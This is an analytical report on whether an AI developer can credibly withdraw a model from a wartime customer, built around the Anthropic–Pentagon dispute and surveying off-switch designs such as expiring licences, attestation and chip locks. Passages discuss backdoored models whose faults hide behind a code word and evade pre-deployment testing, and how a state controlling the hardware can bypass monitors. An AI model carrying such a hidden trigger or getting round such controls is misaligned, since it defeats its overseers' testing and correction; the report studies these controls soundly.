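# Can an AI developer credibly withdraw its model from a customer in wartime?

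## What withdrawal means and what makes it credible

Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy general-purpose AI models from private companies, some of which limit what customers may do with them. The best-documented dispute over such limits is between the US Department of Defense ("the Department", which the present administration calls the Department of War) and the AI developer Anthropic. The Department began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. In 2026 the Department tried and failed to make Anthropic drop both limits, then barred the company from military contracts.

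A developer writes such limits into a usage policy, its contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses. If a customer ignores the policy, the developer can sue or stop serving the customer. Withdrawal means any act by which a developer ends a customer's use of its model, immediately or gradually. A threat of withdrawal is credible when the developer is able to carry it out, would choose to do so, and would not be forced to reverse it.

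### The Anthropic dispute, 2024 to 2026

The dates up to March 2026 come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and most of the later ones come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

- 2024: US defence and intelligence agencies start using Claude.
- March 2025: The Department starts using Claude Gov, a version for national security work.
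- July 2025: The Department awards Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.
- Autumn 2025: The Department demands "all lawful uses". Anthropic keeps two limits.
- 24 February 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sets a deadline of 27 February.
- 26 February: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses.
- 27 February: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Claude, some of them within six months.
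- 3 March: Hegseth signs a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems as a security danger, under two laws.
- 9 March: Anthropic sues in California and Washington.
- 26 March: The California court suspends the measures before it.
- 3 June: The Department reaffirms the designation, as Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported.
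- 27 August: The California court strikes down the designation under one law.
- 25 September: The Washington appeals court upholds it under the other, by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic petitions for a rehearing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026).

### Weights, hosted access and delivered copies

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training the model on a large amount of text. To run the model, someone loads the file onto computers with suitable chips and enters a prompt, meaning a question or an instruction. The computers then calculate a reply from the prompt and the weights. The developer has no part in this calculation, so anyone who has the file and the computers can keep running the model long after breaking with the developer.

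Customers use a model in one of two ways. Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and the customer sends prompts and receives replies over a network. With a delivered copy, the weights are on computers that the customer, its contractor or a cloud company controls, and the developer can't reach them. Some military systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, so a model can work there only as a delivered copy.

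The Department received Claude as a delivered model. Judge Rita Lin of the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic's only role on the Department's systems was to provide the model, either directly to the Department or to a prime contractor (the company that holds the contract with the government). Anthropic also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it has provided a model it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores.

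### Four ways to withdraw

Talk of "pulling" a model runs together four acts that do very different amounts of harm to the customer.

| Act | Example | What the customer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new versions | The developer finishes a stronger model in June and does not offer it to the ministry. | The old model, working as before |
| Ending support | The model turns away an analyst's legitimate questions, and the developer no longer helps to fix it. | The model, faults included |
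| Revoking the licence | The developer writes to a contractor that its right to use the model ends on Friday. | A model that runs, without permission |
| Stopping a running copy | The developer closes the ministry's account, and the next prompt gets no reply. | Nothing |

Refusing to supply new versions hurts a customer only gradually. A developer cannot patch Claude like a word processor; it has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. On the evidence before Judge Lin, a deployed model is static and does not degrade. Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, had argued in March 2026 that Claude might "drift" and get worse as Anthropic fed in new data. If the model is static, a customer refused new versions keeps what it had, but its model falls further behind the newest ones.

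Losing the developer's support can make a model less useful to a customer. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. If Anthropic had already ended support, the agency would have had to work around the refusals or find another model.

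Revoking a licence changes the customer's legal position but doesn't stop the model from running. Judge Lin called the usage policy for the Department's work "a purely contractual limit", one that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Revocation works only if the licence holder fears being taken to court or damaging its reputation with other suppliers. Of the four acts, only stopping a running copy, which Anthropic could not do, deprives the customer of the model the same day.

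### Can it, would it, would it last?

Ability is the easiest of the three tests to apply, because engineers and lawyers can check it in advance. Whether a developer passes depends on the form the withdrawal takes. Anthropic could keep its next model from the Department and stop answering the Department's feedback, even if the Department objected. If the Department had used hosted access, Anthropic could also have closed the account.

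Willingness is harder to judge. The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the logic of credible threats during the Cold War, when the United States was threatening to fight a ruinous war on behalf of other countries and had to convince others that it would. Military planners traditionally study what an enemy can do, but Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment* that deterrence depends on intentions. Declaring an intention proves little, as he wrote: "Saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true."

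Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished two things that people call threats. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does may only be describing its own interests. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents would much rather not strike. The union's kind of threat works only if the threatener can "rearrange or display his own incentives" so that the other side sees he would carry it out if it failed.

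The developer withdraws its model if V > C, where V is how much it values stopping the forbidden use and C is how much it would lose from the penalty for stopping it.

C includes the lost contract and any retaliation by the customer, and the retaliation can make up most of C. Anthropic's agreement with the Department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the California court that the government's measures, if left fully in force, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

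V is vaguer, and it depends on whether withdrawal would stop the use. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting on 24 February that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If one of them would do the same work, withdrawing Claude would not stop the use, and V would include only the value Anthropic places on not taking part and on its reputation for meaning what it says.

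A threat to withdraw can be credible even if withdrawal would hurt the developer more than the customer. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on credible commitments, rejects the common argument that a threat must hurt its target more than it hurts the one who makes it. Whether a company can credibly threaten a large ministry depends on whether V exceeds C, not on the company's size.

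A developer can also stake its reputation in public beforehand, so that giving way becomes damaging in itself. This was Schelling's main device, and he added that such commitments hold better when they rest on a principle than on a point along a scale, where one more small step always looks harmless. Anthropic's conduct fits this description, whether or not anyone there planned it. The company gave up most of its restrictions in private talks but held to two that it could name and explain, and on 26 February Amodei announced that it "cannot in good conscience" accept the Department's terms. After that, a retreat would have hurt the company much more than it would have in January.

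The other side could use the same device. Schelling warned that two parties who both commit themselves can end up unable to move. On 27 February, Hegseth told the public that his decision was final. Positions were softer in private. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

The developer also has to know that the customer has crossed the line, a difficulty that the comparison of V and C leaves out. Slantchev describes how an opponent can wear down a deterrent threat with "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to set off the response. A usage policy is vulnerable to the same tactics. The Department's version of the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and forbade mass surveillance of Americans, and one of Anthropic's stated worries was that Claude might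 collect more about Americans than the user had intended. The breach lies somewhere between permitted analysis and mass surveillance, and a developer that cannot see the prompts is unlikely to find it.

The strength of a threat to withdraw also depends on how long the withdrawal would last. On 27 February Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth said the company would continue serving the Department for up to six months. Three days earlier, he had raised the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. None of these statements settles what the government could lawfully compel, but a developer's threat to withdraw is weak if it expects to be ordered back to work within a week.

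How long a withdrawal must last depends on the customer's replacement time, the time it needs to move its work to another model and get that model approved. In February 2026 Claude was the only model on the Department's classified systems, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, and a defence official said of Anthropic that "we need them and we need them now". The Department later gave its components 180 days to remove the company's products. A cut-off that a government order reversed after ten days would have done a fraction of the harm of one that lasted all 180 days.

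### Why failing one test is enough

The probabilities of passing the three tests multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer sees a 90 per cent chance that the developer can stop the model, an 80 per cent chance that it then would, and a 5 per cent chance that the stoppage would then hold. The chance of a lasting loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 3.6 per cent. If losing the model would set the customer back by 100, its expected loss is 3.6, and it will go ahead with any forbidden use worth more than that. Raising the last probability to 90 per cent would increase the expected loss to about 65, whereas raising the first two to 100 per cent would increase it only to 5. The calculation is rough, since even a short interruption does some harm in the middle of an operation, but it shows why a developer that is able and willing to stop the model may still have little leverage.

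The customer will also ask how likely it is to lose the model if it keeps to the terms. It has a reason to comply only if breaking them makes that loss more likely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Washington appeals court's majority, which feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. An unexpected shutdown threatens a customer whether or not it complies, so this fear gave the Department a reason to drop Claude but no reason to respect the two limits. The fear also counted against Anthropic in court, although the company had no off switch. The ruling may not be final. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it likely that the full court would rehear the case.

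Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move off Claude if it wanted another supplier. Such an offer eases the fear of a sudden loss, but it also weakens any threat to withdraw, because it makes leaving easier for the customer. Judge Lin's account of the negotiations contains no threat by Anthropic to cut the Department off. The company declined new terms, and the government ended the relationship. The dispute is therefore better evidence of what a developer faces when it refuses a customer's terms than of how withdrawal works in practice.

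### Four kinds of customer

Whether a withdrawal would last depends above all on who the customer is and where the developer has its home.

The developer's own government is the hardest customer to leave, because it can use its own laws against the company and punish it in markets unrelated to the contract. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even for non-military work, until the California court blocked it.

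A contractor to that government has no such powers, but it has the government's backing. The Department used Claude through Palantir, an American software company, during the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hegseth claimed that Anthropic later raised concerns with Palantir about that use, which Amodei denied, according to Axios. The Department still cited a question about Claude's use in an operation as part of its case for the designation. A developer that revokes a contractor's licence should therefore expect the government to object. The contractor also has its own government business to protect. After 27 February, defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for a way to end it.

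An allied government has less power over a developer than the developer's home government does. A British ministry that buys from a Californian developer cannot give the company orders under American law, though it may have some power over the company's offices, staff or data centres in Britain. For anything more, it has to persuade the US government, which might pressure the developer, stay out of it or quietly welcome the cut-off.

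A foreign state at war that is not allied with the developer's home state is in the weakest position, because it needs help from a government that owes it nothing and may want it to lose. The same developer's threat to withdraw can therefore be strong against a foreign army but weak against the home state's army. The home state can also make the decision itself, by ordering the developer to cut off a foreign customer it would have preferred to keep or to continue supplying one it wanted to leave.

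## Where the model runs and who can switch it off

A developer's power to stop a model depends mainly on whose computers hold the weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to control AI models while they run, distinguishes the developer, which trains a model, from the deployer, which runs it for users. A company that does both can cut off a customer on its own. If another organisation runs the model, the developer needs that organisation's help, and an army that runs its own copy has no reason to help.

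### The developer's own servers

Under hosted access, the developer holds the weights, and every prompt passes through its computers. If it closes the customer's account or cancels the key the customer's software uses to log in, the next prompt fails. It can also block a single kind of request. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. A contract may limit what the developer's staff can read or store, but they still have technical access to the prompts.

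In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shortly after releasing them. Masnick (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt that it did so after the US government put export controls on both. Because the government forced the shutdown, the episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would choose to cut off a customer. But a developer acting on its own would use the same mechanism, and customers of a hosted model have no copy to use instead.

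### A commercial cloud

Customers can also reach a model through a cloud company, which keeps the weights on its own machines and manages the customer's account. The cloud company can cut a customer off as quickly as a developer could. Depending on its agreement with the cloud company, the developer may also be able to cut the customer off directly, or it may have to ask the cloud company to do so. The agreement also determines how much of the customer's activity the developer can see, which may be little more than total usage.

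An intermediary can also cut off access to a model without the developer. On 27 February 2026, the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, announced that it was suspending all Anthropic models on its USAi service. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

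A cloud company may be less willing than the developer to cut off a customer. Amazon's cloud business serves the US government and held at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeals court. If Anthropic had asked Amazon to cut off the Department, Amazon would have had to weigh that investment against its government business. The developer may also be unable to check from outside that the cloud company has complied. One of the threats Ansari analyzes is a deployer that lies about which model it is running.

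### A government or classified cloud

Governments use separate clouds for sensitive work, run by a cloud company or a prime contractor under the government's security rules. The Department used Claude Gov this way, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The operator holds the weights, and either the operator or the government can remove the model immediately. The developer sees only what the operator and the government choose to share.

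Anthropic had no access to the copies of Claude on the Department's systems, even though the Department had granted it Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. A developer that wants some control inside a classified cloud has to negotiate for it, as OpenAI says it did.

### An air-gapped machine

On an air-gapped system, the customer holds the weights and the chips and controls all access to them. The developer cannot send commands to the machine or see records of its use unless the customer exports them. A new version has to come in on a disk or through some other controlled transfer, and the customer decides whether to load it. Unless the developer built a lock into the copy before delivery, only the customer or its contractor can turn the model off.

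The developer also can't tell whether the customer has stopped using the model. If it revokes the licence and the ministry promises to delete the model, the developer has to take the ministry's word for it or negotiate an inspection.

### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. An army can then run the model without opening an account or telling the developer, and nobody can recall the copies. The army can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Ansari found that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, although controls on the platform around it can survive.

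Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict running models. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one author's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The conclusion about states is still easy to believe, because a government that controls the computers, whether in a classified cloud or an air-gapped machine, can remove or bypass any monitor installed on them.

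### The evidence on Claude Gov

Judge Lin's August 2026 judgment describes in unusual detail what a developer can do with a model after delivering it to a military customer. The evidence came from written declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, who both had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government controlled the systems in question and had started auditing the Anthropic technology on them, and it produced nothing to contradict the declarations.

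Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that watch for harmful activity in real time, and the usage policy. In Claude Gov, the only real-time safeguard is the risk-scoring monitor, which cannot block a reply or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts, so it would get no warning if an analyst at the Department used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and it could not intervene. Anthropic wrote in its brief that it could influence the Department's use of a model only before the model went into operation.

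Anthropic can correct Claude only by supplying a replacement model. The Department and outside cloud providers test the replacement before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results from models and with answers from people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

All this describes the arrangement the Department and Anthropic had at the time. In its brief, Anthropic limits the claim to "existing arrangements", and a different contract could have left the company with more control.

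The developer also keeps some influence after delivery, because training can make a model refuse certain tasks. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The Washington appeals court's majority gave this considerable weight in September 2026, noting that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks government users had requested. One such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model. Anthropic trained Claude Gov differently, so that it would handle classified material that the ordinary version might refuse.

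Training a model to refuse requests is a poor way to withdraw it from a customer. The refusal is built into the weights before delivery and applies to every user of that copy, including those who keep to the terms. Anthropic cannot add a refusal to a delivered copy after a dispute, or remove one after a settlement. But if Claude refuses an officer's request during an operation, it makes little difference to the officer that nobody at Anthropic chose the moment.

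### The claim that Anthropic could disable Claude

The March 2026 designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations if the company felt that the Department had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "backdoors", meaning secret ways into a system. Neither the memorandum nor the rest of the government's file explained how Anthropic could technically do any of this.

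On 17 March Michael went further, telling the California court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dealt only with the risk from new versions of the model. At a hearing that month, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter a deployed copy. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reported that the government also conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude without the Department's consent. The government later told the court that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". Judge Lin took this as a concession that the fear of interference during an operation had been "entirely unfounded".

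Michael had made the related charge that Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions. He based it on a December 2025 meeting. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond the usage policy. Even if Michael's account is right, no technical mechanism would have enforced the requirement to call. An officer who skipped the call would still have had the same model on the same computers, with the same refusals as before.

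The Department still had one technical concern, that Anthropic might secretly change a new version before handing it over, so that the model followed the company's moral and policy judgements instead of the Department's wishes. The government's lawyers called this "model poisoning". The evidence about access to deployed copies is not relevant to this concern, because the developer would make the change while it still had the weights.

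### How far testing answers the remaining concern

The Department's main protection against a poisoned version is to test it before use. Judge Lin noted that the government neither offered evidence that its tests would miss a weakness Anthropic had inserted nor claimed that its audit had found any sign of wrongdoing.

Testing can still miss a rare hidden fault. If the fault appears on a fraction p of prompts and testers try n prompts at random, the chance that they miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 100,000 prompts, testers who try 10,000 will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. They would need to try about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

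The Department improves these odds by testing Claude on the kinds of task it plans to use the model for. A version that had become worse at analysing satellite images would probably do badly when tested on them. But a careful saboteur could tie the fault to a code word, or to some circumstance that arises only in a real operation, and then no number of test prompts would reveal it.

Judge Lin accepted that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip in unwanted functions undetected, but she saw this as no reason to single out Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. Testing therefore protects well against careless or sweeping changes but much less against a well-hidden one, for which the Department has to rely on the supplier's honesty, as it does with other software.

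The Department's stronger protection is control over when it updates the model. Anthropic cannot install a new version itself, so the Department can stop accepting versions as soon as relations sour and keep using a copy it tested before then. That copy will gradually fall behind newer models, but Anthropic cannot sabotage it in response to a dispute that starts after delivery.

Secretly altering a model would be useless as a threat, because the customer would have to know about the fault to be threatened by it, and would then reject the version. The customer could also reject an openly announced change. If Anthropic said that its next model would refuse all surveillance work, the Department could keep the current one, and the effect would be much the same as if Anthropic had offered no new version. Anthropic made a similar point in its defence when it argued that a real saboteur would have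 quietly accepted the Department's terms and done the damage later.

Anthropic's openness did not help it in the appeals court. The majority considered what the company does to its model, regardless of its motives, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. On that reading, a developer takes a legal risk if it builds even a declared limit into a model it sells to the Department.

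### What OpenAI said it kept

On 27 February 2026, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different division of control.

OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, with a "safety stack" of protective systems that OpenAI runs itself. The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort prompts or replies into categories such as permitted and suspect. OpenAI can update them, and it said this would let it verify independently that the Department was respecting its limits. Engineers with security clearance would work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI would not supply models without safety training. If the Department broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

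| | Anthropic, Claude Gov | OpenAI, February 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Anthropic's usage policy, with two limits it would not drop | All lawful purposes, with specific limits written into the contract |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Means of detecting a breach | None of its own | Classifiers and cleared staff |
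| Control during use | None, apart from refusals trained in beforehand | Safety systems that OpenAI can change |

If the classifiers can block prompts as well as flag them, OpenAI could stop a whole category of work while the Department was in the middle of it. Three days after the deal, Michael described a very similar power as an intolerable danger in Anthropic's hands. The Department may have worried less about OpenAI because OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and so seemed less likely to object. If so, the Department objected more to Anthropic's willingness to refuse than to where Claude ran.

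OpenAI's description is a public defence of a deal that was already controversial. It does not identify who holds the weights or which company runs the cloud, and it does not claim that OpenAI could shut the service down at once. A right to terminate the contract is a legal power that could take weeks to use. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI was not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. If another company runs the computers, OpenAI may depend on that company to carry out a cut-off.

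In an internal memo that later appeared in the press, Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI was a competitor and had just signed the kind of contract he had refused, so his view warrants as much caution as OpenAI's own.

OpenAI also argued that where a model runs can rule out some uses. It would not put its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. OpenAI reasoned that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on such a device, so a cloud-only agreement could not support them. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link, but less so for a weapon with a dependable connection, which could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre. To prevent that use, OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers and its contract.

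A developer that keeps its model in the cloud loses some business. A submarine crew or a unit under heavy jamming can't count on a connection, so it needs a local copy, which a developer that insists on being able to switch the model off can't supply. The customer may then buy from a competitor that will hand over the weights. Some of the military work that most worries a developer may therefore go to suppliers that have given up all control over their models.

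### What each form of deployment allows

The table shows which acts of withdrawal a developer can carry out under each form of deployment, assuming that the copy contains no built-in lock and no government intervenes.

| Where the model runs | Refusing new versions | Ending support | Revoking the licence | Stopping a running copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the developer can enforce it by closing the account | Yes, at once |
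| Commercial cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the cloud company may have to enforce it | At once if the developer has the controls; otherwise only with the cloud company's help |
| Classified cloud, model delivered outright (Claude Gov) | Yes | Yes | On paper only | No |
| Classified cloud, developer runs the safeguards (OpenAI's description) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some technical means to back it up | Possibly, by blocking prompts |
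| Air-gapped machine | Yes | Yes | On paper only | No |
| Published weights | Yes, by not publishing the next model | Yes, if it offered any | On paper at most, depending on the licence | No |

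## Building an off switch into a delivered copy

A developer can't stop a delivered copy by closing an account, but it could deliver the model with a lock that stays open only with the developer's continued cooperation. Claude Gov had no such lock. Engineers have built parts of one for commercial customers and proposed stronger versions, mostly for other purposes, such as enforcing export controls on chips. Every design is difficult because the lock has to work on a machine that belongs to the customer it is meant to stop.

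### An expiring licence

A stop signal cannot reliably switch off a distant machine, because the machine's owner can block the signal by unplugging a cable. If the system is air-gapped, the signal never arrives.

An expiring licence avoids this problem. The developer permits the model to run for a fixed period and sends a renewal before that period ends. To withdraw the model, the developer stops sending renewals. The customer gains nothing by cutting the connection, because that also blocks the renewals. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) considers such a switch necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

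The developer must be the only one who can produce a renewal, and each renewal must work only once. Petrie's design achieves this in four steps:

1. The machine generates a long random number.
2. The customer passes the number to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs the number with a secret key and returns the result, which is the licence.
4. The machine checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them, and extends its permission to run.

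Last month's licence is useless this month because the machine has since generated a different number.

None of this needs a permanent connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes machines that check their licences offline and receive renewals by hand or whenever they have a connection. A courier could carry the random number out of an air-gapped site on one disk and bring the licence back on another.

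When a licence expires, the machine can stop or slow down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licences to temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a companion to Ansari's survey, describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a reply that used to take ten seconds would take about 17 minutes.

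### How long the licence should last

Suppose a licence is valid for 30 days and the customer renews it every 7 days, which resets the remaining time to 30 days. If the developer stops granting renewals, the model runs for another 23 to 30 days, depending on how recently the customer last renewed. In general, a licence valid for L days and renewed every R days leaves the customer with between L − R and L days of use.

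The model stops working when its licence runs out, whether the developer has withheld the renewal or the enemy has jammed the unit's satellite link. A shorter licence therefore strengthens the developer's position, but it also gives a jammed unit less time before it loses the model.

| Licence valid for | Customer renews | Model keeps running for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Daily | 2 to 3 days |
| 30 days | Weekly | 23 to 30 days |
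| 180 days | Every 30 days | 150 to 180 days |

The harm to the customer from withdrawal depends on how this margin compares with the time needed to replace the model. The Department allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products. If a customer needs that long to install another model, the 30-day licence leaves it without one for 150 to 157 days. The 180-day licence leaves it without one for at most 30 days, which is too short for withdrawal to be much of a threat.

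The margin also gives the customer time to challenge the withdrawal in court, so the developer could have to defend its decision before it affects the customer's work. Anthropic won its first ruling 17 days after suing the government, and a customer that moved as fast could win one before a 30-day licence expired.

In Petrie's design, the licence covers an amount of computation instead of a number of days, and the allowance shrinks with every operation the chip performs. An army that tripled its use of the model during an offensive would use up an allowance meant to last 30 days in 10. The allowance also starts at zero each time the chip powers on, so a site that had lost contact and then lost electricity would have no model when the power came back, even if it had renewed its licence recently. A version for military use would need to keep its allowance through a power cut.

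### Encrypted weights and attestation

A licence check in ordinary software gives little protection, because the customer's administrators control the software. A stronger design encrypts the weights and releases the decryption key only to a machine that proves what software it is running. This proof is called remote attestation.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has one, along with secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. The machine uses these keys to sign a report on the software it has loaded. Google Cloud runs a service that collects such evidence, compares it with approved values and issues signed claims based on the result. Another server can then release a secret to any machine whose claims meet its requirements. For a delivered model, the developer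 would run that server, and the secret would be the key to the weights. The machine would decrypt the weights only inside the protected area, so the customer could use the model without having a readable copy.

A single attestation check controls only whether the model starts. A machine that already has the key can keep running the model, so the developer has to repeat the check or attach an expiry date to the key.

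Google already sells a product that repeats the check. A customer can run Gemini, Google's language model, in its own building on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The customer buys and maintains the hardware, while Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The server exchanges a regular signal, or "heartbeat", with Google. If the heartbeat fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until contact returns, according to Google Cloud's technical documentation.

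Google describes the heartbeat as a security measure, but the company could presumably also use it to stop the model in about half an hour by no longer answering. A developer can therefore put a commercial model on a customer's premises today and keep something very close to an off switch. The customer has to stay online, however, and a military base would lose the model if its satellite link failed for more than 30 minutes.

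For customers that can't accept this, Google offers an air-gapped version, which Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes as fully disconnected. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers, including governments, to stop using the models and delete them when the agreement ends. So Google enforces the connected version with a technical check but relies on the customer's promise for the air-gapped version, which an army would be more likely to want.

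Ansari, who looked mainly at hosted services, estimated that attestation was two to three years from wide use in those services. It was one of only three controls in the survey that gave even partial protection against a highly capable state.

### Chips that enforce licences

Petrie would build the licence check into an AI chip's basic circuits, scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and halts it when the licensed allowance runs out. To use an unlicensed chip, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

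This kind of off switch is still only a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as needing more research and development. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would then take another 4 years to spread widely.

A cheaper version would change only the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support licences within a year if they had three fairly common security features. Intel already sells processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays for them. But keeping a state from using a chip it owns is much harder than charging ordinary businesses for locked features. Petrie also warns that firmware locks may have single points of failure.

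Most of these proposals would give the switch to a government. Petrie suggests that domestic regulators, or countries that have signed an international agreement, could issue the licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop very large training runs anywhere in the world. An AI developer would control the switch only if the chip's maker and the customer agreed.

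A chip licence is also a clumsy way to withdraw a single model, because when it lapses, everything on the chip stops, including models from other suppliers. If the weights are not encrypted, the customer can move them to chips without a lock, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that a large stock of older chips will stay in use for years.

To withdraw only its own model, a developer has to tie the weights to particular chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The developer could encrypt the weights so that only chosen devices could decrypt them, and the second processor could require an unexpired licence. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but they expect early versions to be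 less secure.

### Models that need a key

A developer can also build the lock into the model. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed a small set of influential weights from a trained model and kept them as the key. The model's answers are close to random without these weights, and putting them back restores its performance.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six image and language benchmarks, using six kinds of neural network. On CIFAR-100, which involves sorting pictures into 100 categories, the locked model was right 1.02 per cent of the time, about as often as someone guessing. Earlier locks tended to fail when someone trained the model further, leaving its accuracy as high as 87 per cent. The new method avoids this by confining all later training to the key, which also lets a developer update the model by sending a new key instead of the whole file.

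The networks in the tests, such as BERT and ResNet-152, are tiny compared with Claude or Gemini, and the method may work less well on larger models. The method protects against a thief who has the locked file but not the key, whereas a military customer that has paid for the model needs the key to use it. Once the customer has put the missing weights back, it holds a complete model, and the developer can't take the key away.

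A keyed model therefore works as an off switch only if the key stays inside protected hardware that erases it when the licence expires. Wang and colleagues also see the method as an addition to such hardware. It would give the developer a second barrier if the locked file leaked.

### The customer has the machine

All these locks are weaker when the customer has the machine in its own building, and weaker still when the customer is a state with its own laboratories. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable states, that makers of commercial AI chips don't design them to withstand physical attacks. Google's heartbeat uses Intel's SGX security technology, in which researchers have repeatedly found flaws. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, current attestation is still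 far from able to resist a state with physical access, though the gap is narrowing.

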